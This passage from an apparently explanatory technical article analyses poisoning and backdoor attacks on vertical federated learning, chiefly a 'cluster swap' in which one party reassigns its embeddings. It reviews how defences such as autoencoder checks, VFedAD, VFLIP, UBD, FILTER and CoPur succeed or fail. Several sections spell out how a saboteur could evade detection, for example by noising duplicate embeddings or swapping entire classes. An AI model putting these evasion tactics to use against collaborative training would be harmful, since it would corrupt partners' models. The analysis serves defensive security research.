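Jiang and colleagues' defence does not need an honest majority, and they report good results even when 90% of parties are malicious. The server gives every party the same small dataset to include in its training, then runs that dataset through each party's model to look for abnormal predictions. In VFL, the telecoms company's bottom model needs telecoms data and produces no predictions by itself, so this test has no direct equivalent either.

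### Limits on gradient size

Tasneem also tested defences that don't compare parties. Gradient clipping caps the length of a gradient g at a chosen value c:

g ← g · min(1, c/‖g‖)

If the cap on gradient length is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size and keeps its direction. This stops one extreme record, or a party that sends enormous numbers, from dominating an update.

A swapped embedding need not be extreme. For a single record, the gradient for the weights of the top model's first layer has length ‖∂L/∂z‖ · ‖h‖, and the embedding h has a normal length because it comes from a real record. If that layer directly produces the class scores, the error term ∂L/∂z is p − y, the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer, and its length can't exceed about 1.41 for any record, honest or swapped. Swapped records may produce larger errors at first, but these shrink as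 the top model learns the false link. A cap low enough to affect these gradients would also slow learning from honest records, and it would leave the gradients' direction unchanged, so they would still train the model toward the false link.

Tasneem reports a 0% detection rate with gradient clipping on all three datasets, but this isn't very informative because clipping caps gradients without identifying anyone as malicious. The more useful result is that all three accuracies were identical with and without clipping. Even small changes to the gradients would probably have altered at least one of them slightly, so the cap may never have taken effect. The tests therefore don't show what a lower cap would have done.

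Clipping the gradients that the server returns to the parties and adding random noise makes labels harder to infer, which can weaken some attacks. When He and Chang did this with the most noise they tested, their backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from over 99% to 47.5%, and the model's ordinary accuracy fell from about 83% to 80%. On a dataset of people's incomes, the backdoor still succeeded every time. Tasneem's attacker, however, already has some labels and doesn't use gradients to infer more.

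### Checking for unusual embeddings

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The first compresses its input into fewer numbers, and the second reconstructs an approximation of the input from them. After training on normal examples, the pair reconstructs similar examples well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a server can flag any embedding whose reconstruction error exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the telecoms company's embeddings have two coordinates, and the second is always twice the first. An autoencoder can store such an embedding as one number, its position along a line. It reconstructs (1, 2) perfectly, but it might reconstruct (2, −1) as (0, 0), the nearest point on the line. The error would be about 2.24, and the server would flag the embedding. If the company instead sends (−2, −4), another customer's embedding, the error is zero and the server would not flag it.

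A better autoencoder wouldn't solve this problem. If a detector's score depends only on the embedding, customer B's embedding gets the same score whether the company sends it for customer B or for customer A. When a party reassigns its embeddings one-to-one among customers, the server still receives the same set of vectors, so a threshold that flags 1% of the honest embeddings flags the same 1% after the swap.

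This argument applies to a fixed bottom model. If the party trains that model on the gradients for its swapped embeddings, the vectors will gradually diverge from those that honest training would have produced. But the server has no vectors from honest training to compare them with, and it will probably have fitted its detector to the vectors it received.

Tasneem reports autoencoder detection rates of 0.4% on MNIST, 1.5% on Fashion-MNIST and 0.7% on UCI-HAR, presumably the shares of swapped embeddings that were flagged. Tasneem doesn't give the threshold, the autoencoder's design or the false-alarm rate. If the autoencoder also flagged about 1% of honest embeddings, these are roughly the rates to expect from a detector that can't tell swapped embeddings from honest ones. If it flagged almost no honest embeddings, a lower threshold would have raised the detection rate, but it would probably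 have raised the false-alarm rate by about as much.

The results also depend on the autoencoder's input and training data, neither of which Tasneem specifies. If it received both parties' embeddings joined together and was trained on correctly matched records, it could in principle have detected the false combinations, so such low rates would be surprising. If it was trained on the records in the attack, it would have learned to treat the false combinations as normal. The method section also lists "smashed-feature reconstruction monitoring" as a separate defence, but the results have no row for it. It may be another name for the autoencoder test, because autoencoders detect anomalies by reconstruction error, or Tasneem may have left the result out.

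Even artificial embeddings can pass this kind of check. He and Chang tried to detect their backdoor's embeddings with two simpler measures. One was the reconstruction error from principal component analysis, which compresses data by keeping only the directions in which it varies most. The other was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a vector's distance from the average relative to the usual spread in that direction. On CIFAR-100, the average Mahalanobis distance was 9.8 for embeddings in general and 8.2 for the backdoor's, so the false embeddings looked more typical than the real ones.

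He and Chang write that the largest Mahalanobis distance for a backdoor embedding was always less than one standard deviation above the general average. But in their figures for NUS-WIDE, a collection of web images, the largest distance was 4.19, above that limit of 4.05. The difference is small, and a threshold that low would still flag many honest embeddings.

### P-GAN, an attack that an autoencoder partly stops

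*A GAN-based data poisoning framework against anomaly detection in vertical federated learning* (Chen, Zan and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack, P-GAN, and an autoencoder defence that works fairly well against it. Like the cluster swap, P-GAN is designed to lower the model's performance and needs some labelled records, but it alters the malicious party's features instead of exchanging embeddings between records.

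The attacker can't see the top model, so it first builds a surrogate. It takes its own bottom model after five passes through the training data, adds a classification layer and trains this surrogate with FixMatch, a method for learning from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. FixMatch makes a slightly altered and a heavily altered copy of each unlabelled image. If the surrogate classifies the slightly altered copy with enough confidence, FixMatch uses the predicted class as the training label for the heavily altered copy.

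The attacker then trains a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks with opposing aims. The generator G produces a small change to the attacker's features x from the features and some random noise z:

x_poisoned = x + G(x, z)

The attacker trains the discriminator to distinguish altered features from clean ones. It trains the generator to alter features so that the surrogate misclassifies them, the discriminator classifies them as clean, and the changes stay small. The generator's loss is a weighted sum of one term for each of these objectives. The attacker then applies the generator to part of its data during joint training.

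Chen and colleagues tested this with two parties, each with half of every image. They report that the surrogate was more than 70% accurate on training images once the attacker had over 160 labelled samples, which they call a small share of the 50,000 to 60,000 images. But these label counts seem to be *per class*. With only ten labels, the surrogate scored 42.5% on test images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Ten labelled images in total could cover at most ten classes, so accuracy should have been around 10% or lower. If the counts are per class, 160 labels mean 1,600 images for MNIST and 16,000 for CIFAR-100, about a third of its training set.

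In the defence, the server joins both parties' embeddings for each record and groups the records by their true labels. It flags the records that an autoencoder reconstructs badly, using a separate threshold for each label, then removes them and trains on the rest.

The table shows results when the attacker altered 20% of its records. The F1 score combines precision (the share of records assigned to a class that belong there) with recall (the share of the class's records that the model finds), and a perfect score is 1.

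| F1 score | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.972 | 0.945 | 0.725 |
| P-GAN, no defence | 0.824 | 0.809 | 0.596 |
| P-GAN, with autoencoder | 0.916 | 0.888 | 0.642 |

The defence recovered 62% of the lost performance on MNIST, 58% on CIFAR-10 and 36% on CIFAR-100. Chen and colleagues don't report how many honest records it removed.

P-GAN also faces a trade-off that a full cluster swap largely avoids. When Chen and colleagues adjusted the generator to make larger changes, the attack did more damage, but the autoencoder became more effective against it. A cluster swap can completely change a record's meaning while every vector remains genuine.

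The two defences also differ. Chen and colleagues' autoencoder uses the labels and both parties' embeddings, so it could probably detect some swaps. Suppose there are 1,000 images of the digit 3, and the malicious party sends embeddings of 7s for 200 of them. The other 800 records still have a correct combination of embeddings, so the autoencoder learns to reconstruct it and may flag the 200 swapped records.

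If the party sends 7s for all 1,000, the autoencoder's training data contains only the false combination for that label, so the autoencoder learns to treat it as normal. Chen and colleagues found that their defence weakened as the share of altered records grew, but they didn't test shares above 20%. In the four-class example, swapping every record did far more damage than swapping some. A defence like this might therefore stop the less harmful versions of the attack but miss the worst one.

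### What a check on one party's messages can catch

A check that ignores the labels and the other parties can still catch vectors that no real record would produce, such as those from a clumsy attacker or a software fault that fills half of an embedding with zeros. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, one such check completely stopped an earlier attack that built embeddings to sway the model as much as possible.

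It can also catch a cluster swap if the party reuses its records too often. In the fraud example, the telecoms company has to use 50 customers' embeddings for the other 950. A batch of 256 customers would include about 243 of those 950, with at most 50 different embeddings among them, so at least 193 would be repeats. The bottom model doesn't change within a batch, so the copies would normally be identical, and the bank could find them by searching for duplicates. The company could avoid this by adding a little noise to each copy.

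A swap that sends the same cluster's embeddings for several groups could be harder to hide. If the party never sends embeddings from clusters 2 and 3 during training, an autoencoder trained on its messages may reconstruct them badly when they first appear at inference. The bank would then get an alarm only after the party had started sending the correct embeddings.

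## Can disagreement between the parties' data reveal the attack?

A swapped embedding looks normal by itself, but it may not fit what the other party sends for the same record. Tasneem suggests future work on defences that enforce consistency between views, although one already existed. *VFedAD* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) scores each record by how poorly the parties' data about it agree. Nobody appears to have tested it against a cluster swap.

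Lai and colleagues use the example of a hospital and a supermarket. If a customer has diabetes, the hospital's data show abnormal blood sugar, and the supermarket's data probably show that he buys few sweets. One diabetic who buys a lot of sweets proves nothing, but many would suggest that someone has mixed up the records.

### Three attacks and a theorem

Lai and colleagues define three kinds of attack:

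- Random failure replaces some of a party's records with random values, as a broken sensor might.
- Random mismatch shuffles some of a party's records, so that they no longer line up with the other parties' records.
- Targeted tampering changes a party's data to follow a distribution that the attacker has chosen, for example by giving some users the facial features of a target person.

A cluster swap fits the definition of targeted tampering, because the saboteur makes one group's data look like another's.

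The paper's main theorem states that each attack lowers the mutual information between the parties' data. The proof assumes that each party's data reveal a record's class without error, so that honest parties always agree. If class i makes up a share p_i of the records, the mutual information is then

I = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i

With four equally common classes, the mutual information I is 2 bits. If random failure affects a share α of one party's records, (1 − α)·I remains, which is 1.6 bits for α = 0.2. Random mismatch at the same rate leaves only about 1.15 bits, because in the proof random values can be recognised as noise, while a shuffled record looks real.

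Targeted tampering can take many forms, so the proof considers only one. The attacker replaces its data for class 1 with data from class 2, and the mutual information becomes

I′ = I + p_1 log₂(p_1/(p_1 + p_2)) + p_2 log₂(p_2/(p_1 + p_2))

Both added terms are negative. With four equal classes, I′ is 1.5 bits, because half the records now look like class 2, and each of those could belong to either of two classes.

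Lai and colleagues also estimated mutual information on Caltech-7, a set of images in seven categories. The estimate fell under all three attacks as the share of poisoned records grew.

### How VFedAD scores a record

VFedAD trains an encoder for each party and scores every record, rather than testing the mutual information directly. The training has two goals, neither of which needs labels.

One goal is to make the parties' vectors for the same record recognisable as a pair. For parties k and l and a batch of N records, the contrastive loss is

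L_CL = −(1/N) Σ_i log [ exp(sim(z_i^k, z_i^l)) / Σ_j exp(sim(z_i^k, z_j^l)) ]

where z_i^k is party k's vector for record i and sim measures how similar two vectors are. (The paper defines sim as Euclidean distance, which would reward pairs for being far apart, so it presumably means the negative distance.) The loss is low when each vector resembles its partner more than it resembles the other party's vectors for other records. The mutual information is at least log N − L_CL, so lowering the loss raises this guaranteed minimum.

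The other goal is to remove whatever one party's data cannot reveal about the other's. For two parties, the cross-client prediction loss is

L_CP = (1/N) Σ_i [ ‖z_i^k − g_{l→k}(z_i^l)‖² + ‖z_i^l − g_{k→l}(z_i^k)‖² ]

where g_{l→k} is a network that predicts party k's vector from party l's. With more parties, VFedAD arranges the predictions in a ring, so that party 1 predicts party 2, party 2 predicts party 3, and the last party predicts party 1. Six parties then need six predictors instead of 30, and the ring worked about as well in tests as predicting every party from every other.

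After training, each record's anomaly score is the sum of its client consistency score and its neighbour consistency score. The client consistency score is the record's prediction error around the ring. The neighbour consistency score is the sum of the squared distances from the record's joined vector, which contains all the parties' vectors for that record, to its five nearest neighbours. The server removes the records with the highest anomaly scores before the main training begins.

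### Results on small picture datasets

Lai and colleagues tested the method on three real datasets and a synthetic one with 400 records. The AUC in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned record gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. The accuracies are for VAFL, a VFL algorithm in which the parties can update their models at different times. In the poisoned and filtered cases, 15% of the records were poisoned, and the filter removed the 15% with the highest scores.

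| | MSRC-v1 | AWA-10 | Caltech-7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 210 | 800 | 1,474 |
| Parties | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| AUC | 0.967 | 0.912 | 0.957 |
| Accuracy, poisoned | 80.71% | 36.66% | 92.00% |
| Accuracy, after filtering | 90.00% | 43.67% | 97.50% |
| Accuracy, clean data | 94.33% | 43.95% | 97.96% |

Filtering recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy on MSRC-v1 and over 90% on the other two datasets. These gains depended heavily on how many records the filter removed. Removing only 5% of the MSRC-v1 records raised accuracy to 82.50%, and a real server wouldn't know the right percentage to remove. Lai and colleagues measured accuracy on the records that remained after filtering, so some of the improvement may come from dropping difficult records from the test.

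The paper gives one AUC per dataset, without separating the three attacks, so it's unclear how well the method detects targeted tampering in particular.

The parties' data in these tests are also unusually easy to compare, because each party holds a different numerical description of the same picture, such as its colours or the directions of its edges. A bank's data reveal much less about a telecoms company's data. In the invented fraud example, the mutual information between an unusual transfer and a new SIM card is only about 0.01 bits, although the combination identifies most of the fraud.

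A filter could even do harm there. Suppose the bank predicts each sign from the other and adds the squared errors, as the client consistency score does. Customers with both signs score 1.28, those with only one score 0.96, and those with neither score almost zero. Removing the highest-scoring 1% of records would delete the 10 customers with both signs, 9 of whom are fraud victims. VFedAD uses learned vectors instead of the raw signs, but it also flags rare combinations as suspicious. In fraud detection, these may be the cases the partners want to find.

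### A complete swap keeps all the information

The theorem does not hold for every kind of targeted tampering. The table shows the mutual information for four equal classes and error-free views. The one-to-one swap exchanges class 1 with class 2 and class 3 with class 4. These figures are calculated from the definition, not taken from published measurements.

| What the malicious party sends | Mutual information |
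|---|---|
| true data | 2 bits |
| class 2 data for class 1, otherwise true data | 1.5 bits |
| one-to-one swap for 20% of records | 1.28 bits |
| one-to-one swap for 50% of records | 1 bit |
| one-to-one swap for 80% of records | 1.28 bits |
| one-to-one swap for all records | 2 bits |
| class 4 data for classes 1 to 3, class 1 data for class 4 | 0.81 bits |

Mutual information falls until the party has swapped half the records, then rises. After a complete swap it returns to 2 bits, because the bank's class still determines the telecoms company's class.

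Lai and colleagues prove the same principle in an appendix to the VFedAD paper, showing that when two variables determine each other, their mutual information equals the entropy of either one. They use this to justify the ring of predictors, but it also makes a complete one-to-one swap a counterexample to their theorem as worded. Their proof avoids the problem by considering only a merger of two classes.

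The last row of the table shows the most-distant rule applied literally when three clusters have the same furthest neighbour, which loses more than half the information. If Tasneem's clusters often shared a furthest neighbour, measuring mutual information could in principle have revealed the attack. But the bank would need to know how high the value should be, and it has no honest version of its partner's data for comparison.

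### When swapped records are the majority

VFedAD's predictors learn from the same data they later check, so they learn whichever link is more common. Suppose that records fall into two equal groups, A and B, and that the telecoms company's vector is a single number, 1 for group A and −1 for group B. The company swaps a share s of the records in each group. A predictor that minimises squared error learns the average, so it predicts 1 − 2s for a record that the bank places in group A.

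| Share swapped | Prediction for group A | Error on true records | Error on swapped records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.16 | 2.56 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | −0.6 | 2.56 | 0.16 |
| 100% | −1 | (none left) | 0 |

When 20% of the records are swapped, they stand out. At 50%, the errors are equal, so the score is useless. At 80%, the true records get the high scores, so the filter would remove the remaining correct data and strengthen the false link. At 100%, every swapped record matches the prediction exactly.

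The published tests of VFedAD's protection, with 15% of records poisoned, don't cover this situation. Checking records against their nearest neighbours wouldn't help much, because if the company swaps hundreds of records between the same two groups, each swapped record has many close neighbours with the same false combination.

Another problem is that Lai and colleagues run the filter before the main training, assuming that the poison is already in the data. A saboteur could submit correct data for this check and start swapping when the main training begins. To prevent this, the bank would have to score the embeddings that the top model learns from.

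### Could a sharper test notice the missing details?

The calculations above treat each group as uniform, but members of a real group differ in ways that both parties may see. These differences might let the bank detect even a complete swap, although this is an inference and not a published result.

Suppose images of four equally common digits are each cut in half between two parties. Half the examples of each digit slant left and half slant right, and the slant is visible in both halves. Each party's half therefore shows one of eight equally common combinations of digit and slant, and the mutual information between the halves is 3 bits. The malicious party then swaps the digits but draws the replacement images at random, as Tasneem describes. Half of a left-slanting 1 may now be paired with half of a right-slanting 7. The digit in one half still determines the digit in the other, but the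 slant in one half no longer determines the slant in the other, so the mutual information drops to 2 bits.

VFedAD's contrastive loss responds to such details because it measures how well individual records can be matched. The loss could approach zero in a batch of 256 images that are all distinctive. If only the digit pairing survives, each image has 64 equally good candidates, so the average loss cannot fall below 6 bits.

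The bank still needs to know what loss to expect from an honest partner. For comparison, it could take all records with one label, train a model to predict the partner's embeddings from its own, and test the model on held-out records. It would then shuffle the partner's embeddings among the records with that label and repeat the test. If the parties' data belong to the same records, the original pairing should give better predictions than the shuffled one. If the partner has drawn replacements at random from records with that label, shuffling should make no difference.

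This test has two weaknesses. Honest partners' data may have nothing in common beyond the label, in which case shuffling would make no difference either. A careful saboteur could also preserve the details, using only its own data, by replacing each left-slanting 1 with a left-slanting 7. It would have to guess which details the bank can see, but it could try to preserve all the main ones.

### Comparing training with later use

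A cross-party check can also look for a change after training. In the defence that *VFLIP* describes, the server trains a masked autoencoder on the embeddings from the last pass through the training data. It hides one party's embedding and trains the network to reconstruct it from the others. Once the model is in use, the server reconstructs party i's embedding h_i from party j's alone and calculates the error

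s_{j→i} = ‖ĥ_{j→i} − h_i‖

where ĥ_{j→i} is the reconstruction. Party j votes against party i if the error is more than 2 standard deviations above the training average (2.5 for one dataset). The server flags an embedding that gets votes from more than half of all parties.

This works against backdoors because the attacker's trigger appears with one label during training and with other labels afterwards. Across all tests, the defence cut the average success rate of two backdoors from 84.4% to 7.57%. With four parties and one attacker, average accuracy fell by about 2 to 3 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

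A cluster swap also changes the relationship between the parties' embeddings when training ends. In the two-group example, a predictor trained on a complete swap outputs −1 for a record in group A. After training, the telecoms company sends the correct value, 1, so the error rises from 0 to 2. The bank could notice this within the first few predictions, long before it learned which transfers were fraudulent.

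But the bank would not know whether the partner's data was false during training or afterwards. A partner that was honest during training and began swapping afterwards would produce the same change. VFLIP's voting rule could never flag anything in a two-party project, because it requires more than one vote and each party has only one partner to vote against it. The bank would have to replace the vote with a simple threshold.

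A saboteur might also try to influence the last training pass, the only one the autoencoder learns from. *VFLIP* tested a similar tactic, in which the attacker added its trigger to records with other labels during that pass. This weakened the detector slightly but the backdoor much more. A saboteur that sent correct embeddings in the last pass would also weaken its own attack, because the top model would start learning the true link.

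### Comparing embeddings with labels and losses

The server can also compare what a party sends with the labels and the model's errors, which it knows in any two-party project. *Universal Backdoor Defense via Label Consistency in Vertical Federated Learning* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence called UBD that looks for unusual groups of embeddings under one label. *FILTER* (Hu, Chen and Wang, 2026) looks for nearly identical embeddings and for records on which the model's error is suspiciously low.

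Both defences work well against the backdoors they were designed for. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with two parties. LRB swaps the embeddings of triggered records with those of records in the target class. VILLAIN adds a fixed pattern to embeddings, and Optimal Trigger replaces them with an artificial vector. BadVFL puts the trigger in the attacker's input features.

| Defence | Attack | Attack success, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
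|---|---|---|---|
| UBD | LRB | 94.1% → 1.7% | 73.5% → 76.5% |
| UBD | VILLAIN | 99.8% → 1.4% | 82.5% → 82.5% |
| FILTER | VILLAIN | 91.0% → 10.5% | 72.3% → 70.7% |
| FILTER | Optimal Trigger | 94.0% → 0.2% | 72.6% → 69.5% |
| FILTER | BadVFL | 73.1% → 23.3% | 71.9% → 70.2% |

The two sets of results come from different systems, so they don't show which defence is better.

### UBD assumes that the smaller group is poisoned

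UBD starts after training, using the embeddings that the server has kept. For each class, it selects the records that the model classifies correctly and divides their embeddings into two clusters. It treats the smaller cluster as poisoned. The difference between that cluster's average and the average of a few clean records from the same class gives an estimate of the trigger:

δ = mean(smaller cluster) − mean(clean records)

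For each class, the server adds δ to clean records from the other classes and counts how many the model then assigns to that class. The class with the highest count is the suspected target. The server then retrains only its top model, so that adding δ no longer moves records into that class and the model still classifies clean records correctly.

LRB is the closest of these attacks to a cluster swap, since it also moves embeddings between records. At a poisoning rate of 1%, UBD's detection step found 89% of LRB's poisoned records on CIFAR-10, with a false-alarm rate of about 9%. On CINIC-10, a larger collection of similar pictures, it found 60%, with a false-alarm rate of 40%. For VILLAIN on CINIC-10, it found 53%, with a false-alarm rate of 44%, which is barely better than guessing. VILLAIN's backdoor success rate on CINIC-10 still fell from 99.9% to 5.7%, so the estimated trigger can be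 useful even if the server identifies the poisoned records badly.

Chen and colleagues justify the choice of the smaller cluster by arguing that attackers have limited knowledge and can poison only a few records. They tested poisoning rates up to 10%. A saboteur that sorts all its records into groups can swap far more. If it swaps 80% of a class, the smaller cluster contains the correct embeddings. If it swaps the whole class, the two clusters reflect some ordinary difference, such as slant, and neither is more correct. Selecting correctly classified records doesn't help, because a top model that has learned the false link classifies the swapped records correctly.

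UBD also requires clean embeddings for 5% of the training records, and in VFL these have to come from the partner. The telecoms company could swap these too, leaving the bank without a clean sample. If it sent the true embeddings instead, the bank could expose the attack without UBD by running the model on them. In the earlier four-class example, the model's accuracy on true embeddings was about 3% after a complete swap.

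### FILTER assumes that poisoned records are easy to learn

FILTER's embedding filter compares the vectors that one party sends for records with the same label. If several are less than 0.001 apart, the server groups them, and it assigns random labels to the records in the party's largest group. This stops attacks that send the same artificial vector repeatedly. Removing the filter raised Optimal Trigger's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 0.2% to 84.9%. A swap would set off the filter only if the party reused the same records within a batch and didn't disguise the copies.

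The loss filter relies on an observation about backdoors: a model learns a trigger quickly and fits it closely, so poisoned records have unusually low losses late in training. In the tests, the server trained normally for 85 of 100 passes, then started a second top model from scratch. At first, it trained the second model only on the 15% of records in each batch with the highest losses, which should contain few poisoned ones. It then gradually raised the share to about 90%, choosing records by the score

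score = L_old / |L_old − L_new|

where L_old and L_new are a record's losses under the two models. A triggered record might have losses of 0.01 and 3, giving a score of about 0.003. An ordinary record with losses of 0.05 and 0.1 scores 1. Low scores are suspicious, and at the end the server shuffles the labels of the lowest-scoring 10% to erase what remains of the backdoor. It uses the second model for predictions.

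Hu and colleagues poisoned 3% of the records and gave FILTER a combined score for accuracy and protection, where 1 means that it blocked the attack completely without losing accuracy. They report that the score was at least 0.8 in every test, but their results include a score of 0.687 for BadVFL on MNIST. They suggest that FILTER may work less well when the backdoor succeeds less often, because the poisoned records then have higher losses.

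Swapped records are a more serious problem for the loss filter because they have no trigger that makes them easy to learn. If the telecoms company swaps 20% of its records, the swapped records contradict the majority and should have higher losses, unless the original model has memorised them. The server would then begin training the second model mostly on swapped records. A swapped record might have a loss of 3 under the old model and 0.1 under the new one, for a score of about 1.03. An honest record with these losses reversed would score about 0.03, so FILTER would treat the honest record as the suspicious one. Adding more records later could correct some of this error, but no published test shows how much.

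If the company swaps every record, the old model has learned the false link and fits the swapped records as well as it would have fitted honest ones. The records with the highest losses are the ones that are hardest to classify. Because every record is swapped, the second model learns the same false link whichever records the server chooses to train it on.

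## Can the server restore or outweigh a corrupted party's contribution?

A server that detects a false embedding still needs an input from that party to make a prediction. Some defences estimate what the party should have sent, while others limit how far one party can change the result. Both rely on the honest parties' data, which is limited in a two-party project because only one party is honest.

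### How CoPur repairs embeddings

*CoPur* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes a repair method for sensors that all belong to one operator, such as those in a phone and a smartwatch. Each sensor sends an embedding to a central server, as a party in VFL does. After training, an attacker takes over a few sensors and sends whatever vectors it likes.

The method assumes that honest embeddings are related, so the joined vector lies on a surface with fewer dimensions than the full vector space. It also assumes that the attacker controls only a few parties, so most blocks of the vector, each sent by one party, are correct. The server therefore looks for a point on the surface that differs from the received vector in as few blocks as possible.

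An autoencoder, trained on honest embeddings, represents the surface. A vector l lies on it if the encoder E and decoder D reproduce l exactly. If the server receives the vector h, its task is to

minimise Σ_i 1{[h − l]_i ≠ 0} subject to D(E(l)) = l

where [h − l]_i is the change to party i's block, and the term 1{…} equals 1 if there is any change and 0 if there is none. This problem is too hard to solve exactly for many parties, so the server minimises the total length of the changes instead:

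minimise Σ_i ‖[h − l]_i‖ subject to D(E(l)) = l

Suppose that three parties should all send the same number, and the server receives 2, 2 and 9. The surface is then the line of points (t, t, t), and the total change is

|2 − t| + |2 − t| + |9 − t|

The sum of the distances is smallest at t = 2, where it equals 7. Least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared distances, would give the average, 4.33. If the attacker sent 900 instead of 9, the least-squares answer would rise to 301.33, but minimising the unsquared distances would still give 2.

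In this example the method takes the median. A median of raw embeddings is meaningless because the parties' coordinates are unrelated. But the autoencoder has learned how the blocks relate to each other, so the server can compare what each block implies about the whole record.

Real autoencoders reproduce honest embeddings only approximately, so the practical version lets the repaired vector lie slightly off the surface. The server passes this vector through the autoencoder and then to a top model trained on the autoencoder's outputs. According to the *Supplemental Material for CoPur*, this takes a few seconds per record, which would be acceptable for a loan application but slow for card payments.

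### When is recovery possible?

Liu, Xie and colleagues prove that the server recovers the true embeddings if honest parties' blocks differ enough between records. Let v be the difference between any two points on the surface. The condition is

Σ_{i honest} ‖v_i‖ > Σ_{i corrupted} ‖v_i‖

The condition must hold for every pair of points. To guarantee recovery whichever q parties the attacker corrupts, it must also hold for every set of q parties, and q must be less than half the total number of parties.

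To prove this, let l* be the true vector and e_i the error in corrupted party i's block. If the server chooses l*, it must change the corrupted blocks by a total of Σ‖e_i‖. If it chooses another point l* − v, it must change each honest block by ‖v_i‖ and each corrupted block by ‖e_i + v_i‖, which is at least ‖e_i‖ − ‖v_i‖. Compared with l*, the other point therefore adds Σ‖v_i‖ over the honest blocks and removes at most Σ‖v_i‖ over the corrupted ones. Under the condition, the amount added is always larger than the amount removed, so l* requires the smallest total change however large the errors are.

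If three parties should all send the same number, any two points differ equally in every block, so the two honest blocks together outweigh the corrupted one. But the honest blocks can't outweigh it when two records differ only in the corrupted party's block. In the fraud example, two customers who both made an unusual transfer may differ only in whether they have a new SIM card. If the telecoms company hides the new card, the bank's data can't reveal it. Adding an online retailer would help only if its data also reflected the change.

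The more unique information a partner contributes, the less of it the server can restore. If the other parties' data fully determined a partner's embedding, the server could restore it perfectly, but the embedding would add no new information.

The guarantee is also hard to check. The supplement gives values only for extreme cases, such as when all parties send identical embeddings, in which case almost half of them can be malicious. The researchers do not yet have a practical way to calculate how many corrupted parties the method can tolerate with an ordinary trained autoencoder.

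### Two parties cannot settle who is wrong

Suppose there are only two parties, they should send the same number, and the server receives 2 and 9. Changing both numbers to match any value from 2 to 9 requires a total change of 7. Counting changed blocks instead narrows the choice to 2 or 9, but gives no reason to prefer either. The general guarantee doesn't apply because one corrupted party is half of the total.

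A difference in scale can break the tie, but not in a way the bank could trust. Suppose the bank's embedding is ten times the shared value, while the telecoms company sends the value itself. The true value is 2, but the telecoms company claims 9, so the server receives 20 and 9. Choosing 2 means changing the telecoms company's embedding by 7, while choosing 9 means changing the bank's by 70, so the server correctly chooses 2.

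If the telecoms company had always multiplied its embeddings by 100, the server would receive 20 and 900. Choosing 2 would require a change of 700, but choosing 9 would still require a change of only 70, so the server would choose the false value. The company can influence this scale because it controls its own bottom model. The server could give both blocks the same spread, but then the two choices would tie again.

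If its block and its partner's disagree, a bank that runs the server could trust its own. The repaired embedding would then contain only what the bank could already infer from its own data, so the bank would in effect be working without the partner.

### Feature flipping and CoPur's results

Liu, Xie and colleagues also propose an untargeted attack called feature flipping. The malicious party reverses the sign of its embedding and multiplies it by a factor a:

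h_i = −a · l_i

With a = 10, the embedding (0.5, −1) becomes (−5, 10). The attacker doesn't need to know the labels, the top model or anyone else's data, and it can wait to attack until the model is in use.

The experiments used two datasets. NUS-WIDE contains web images with text tags, divided among four parties. ExtraSensory contains sensor data from phones and watches; the experiments used one user's records, divided among ten parties, to predict whether the user was sitting. The table shows accuracy when one party attacks. The targeted attack pushes predictions toward a wrong class using the top model's gradients and the other parties' embeddings, which a real party would rarely have. "Projection" passes the received vector through the autoencoder without searching for the corrupted blocks.

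| Attack | Defence | NUS-WIDE | ExtraSensory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | none | 4.5% | 40.4% |
| Targeted | projection | 81.3% | 53.6% |
| Targeted | CoPur | 83.7% | 79.0% |
| Flipping, a = 10 | none | 68.4% | 69.6% |
| Flipping, a = 10 | projection | 64.3% | 75.0% |
| Flipping, a = 10 | CoPur | 82.1% | 82.6% |

The largest improvement, from 4.5% to 83.7%, was for the targeted attack, and simple projection achieved most of it. Under flipping, the best alternative was adversarial training, which trains the top model on deliberately distorted embeddings. It scored 80.8% on NUS-WIDE and 78.9% on ExtraSensory, which were 1.3 and 3.7 percentage points below CoPur. Without an attack, CoPur scored 85.7% on ExtraSensory, compared with 83.5% for the undefended model.

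Flipping is easier to notice than a cluster swap, since an embedding ten times its usual length would fail a basic outlier check. *RIP* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2024) offers a better comparison by testing CoPur against LR-BA, an attack on a trained model. The attacker averages its embeddings for the class it wants, then adjusts the average using a small network that predicts labels. CoPur was vulnerable in most of the tests. The paper suggests that LR-BA's embeddings lie on or near the learned surface, so the repair leaves them unchanged.

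That is a bad sign for defences against embeddings that look valid individually. In principle, one party's embedding of a dog shouldn't fit three other parties' embeddings of a cat. If the server accepts the combination, the autoencoder has probably learned to accept too wide a range of combinations. However, LR-BA constructs its vectors to change a prediction, whereas a cluster swap sends real embeddings, so the success rates could differ.

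### A surface learned from swapped embeddings

CoPur requires an autoencoder trained on uncorrupted embeddings. Liu, Xie and colleagues justify this requirement by noting that one operator owns all the sensors and can protect them during training. They expect a malicious party in VFL would probably attack during training as well. A cluster swap violates the requirement because it puts false combinations in the training data.

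With three parties, the repair could still work, for an odd reason. Suppose that an honest embedding is 1 for group A and −1 for group B, and that the bank and retailer are honest while the telecoms company swaps every record. In the order bank, retailer, telecoms company, the server learns a surface with two points:

(1, 1, −1) for group A and (−1, −1, 1) for group B

After training, the telecoms company sends true values, and a group A record arrives as (1, 1, 1). Moving it to the first point requires a change of 2, and moving it to the second requires 4. The server therefore replaces the company's true value with the false one it learned in training. The top model learned the same false link, so it correctly predicts group A.

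With only the bank and the telecoms company, the learned points are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the record arrives as (1, 1). Both points are 2 away from the record, so the server can't choose between them. The three-party repair also relies on both honest parties being able to identify the group. Nobody appears to have tested this repair against a cluster swap.

### Repairing poisoned training data

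An earlier paper by some of the same researchers does cover poisoned training. Liu, Xie and colleagues, in *RVFR* (2021), start by training each party's bottom model separately with the server, so that a malicious party can't affect the others through a shared top model. The server then stores all the final embeddings in a matrix H, with one column per record, and splits it into two parts:

H = L + S

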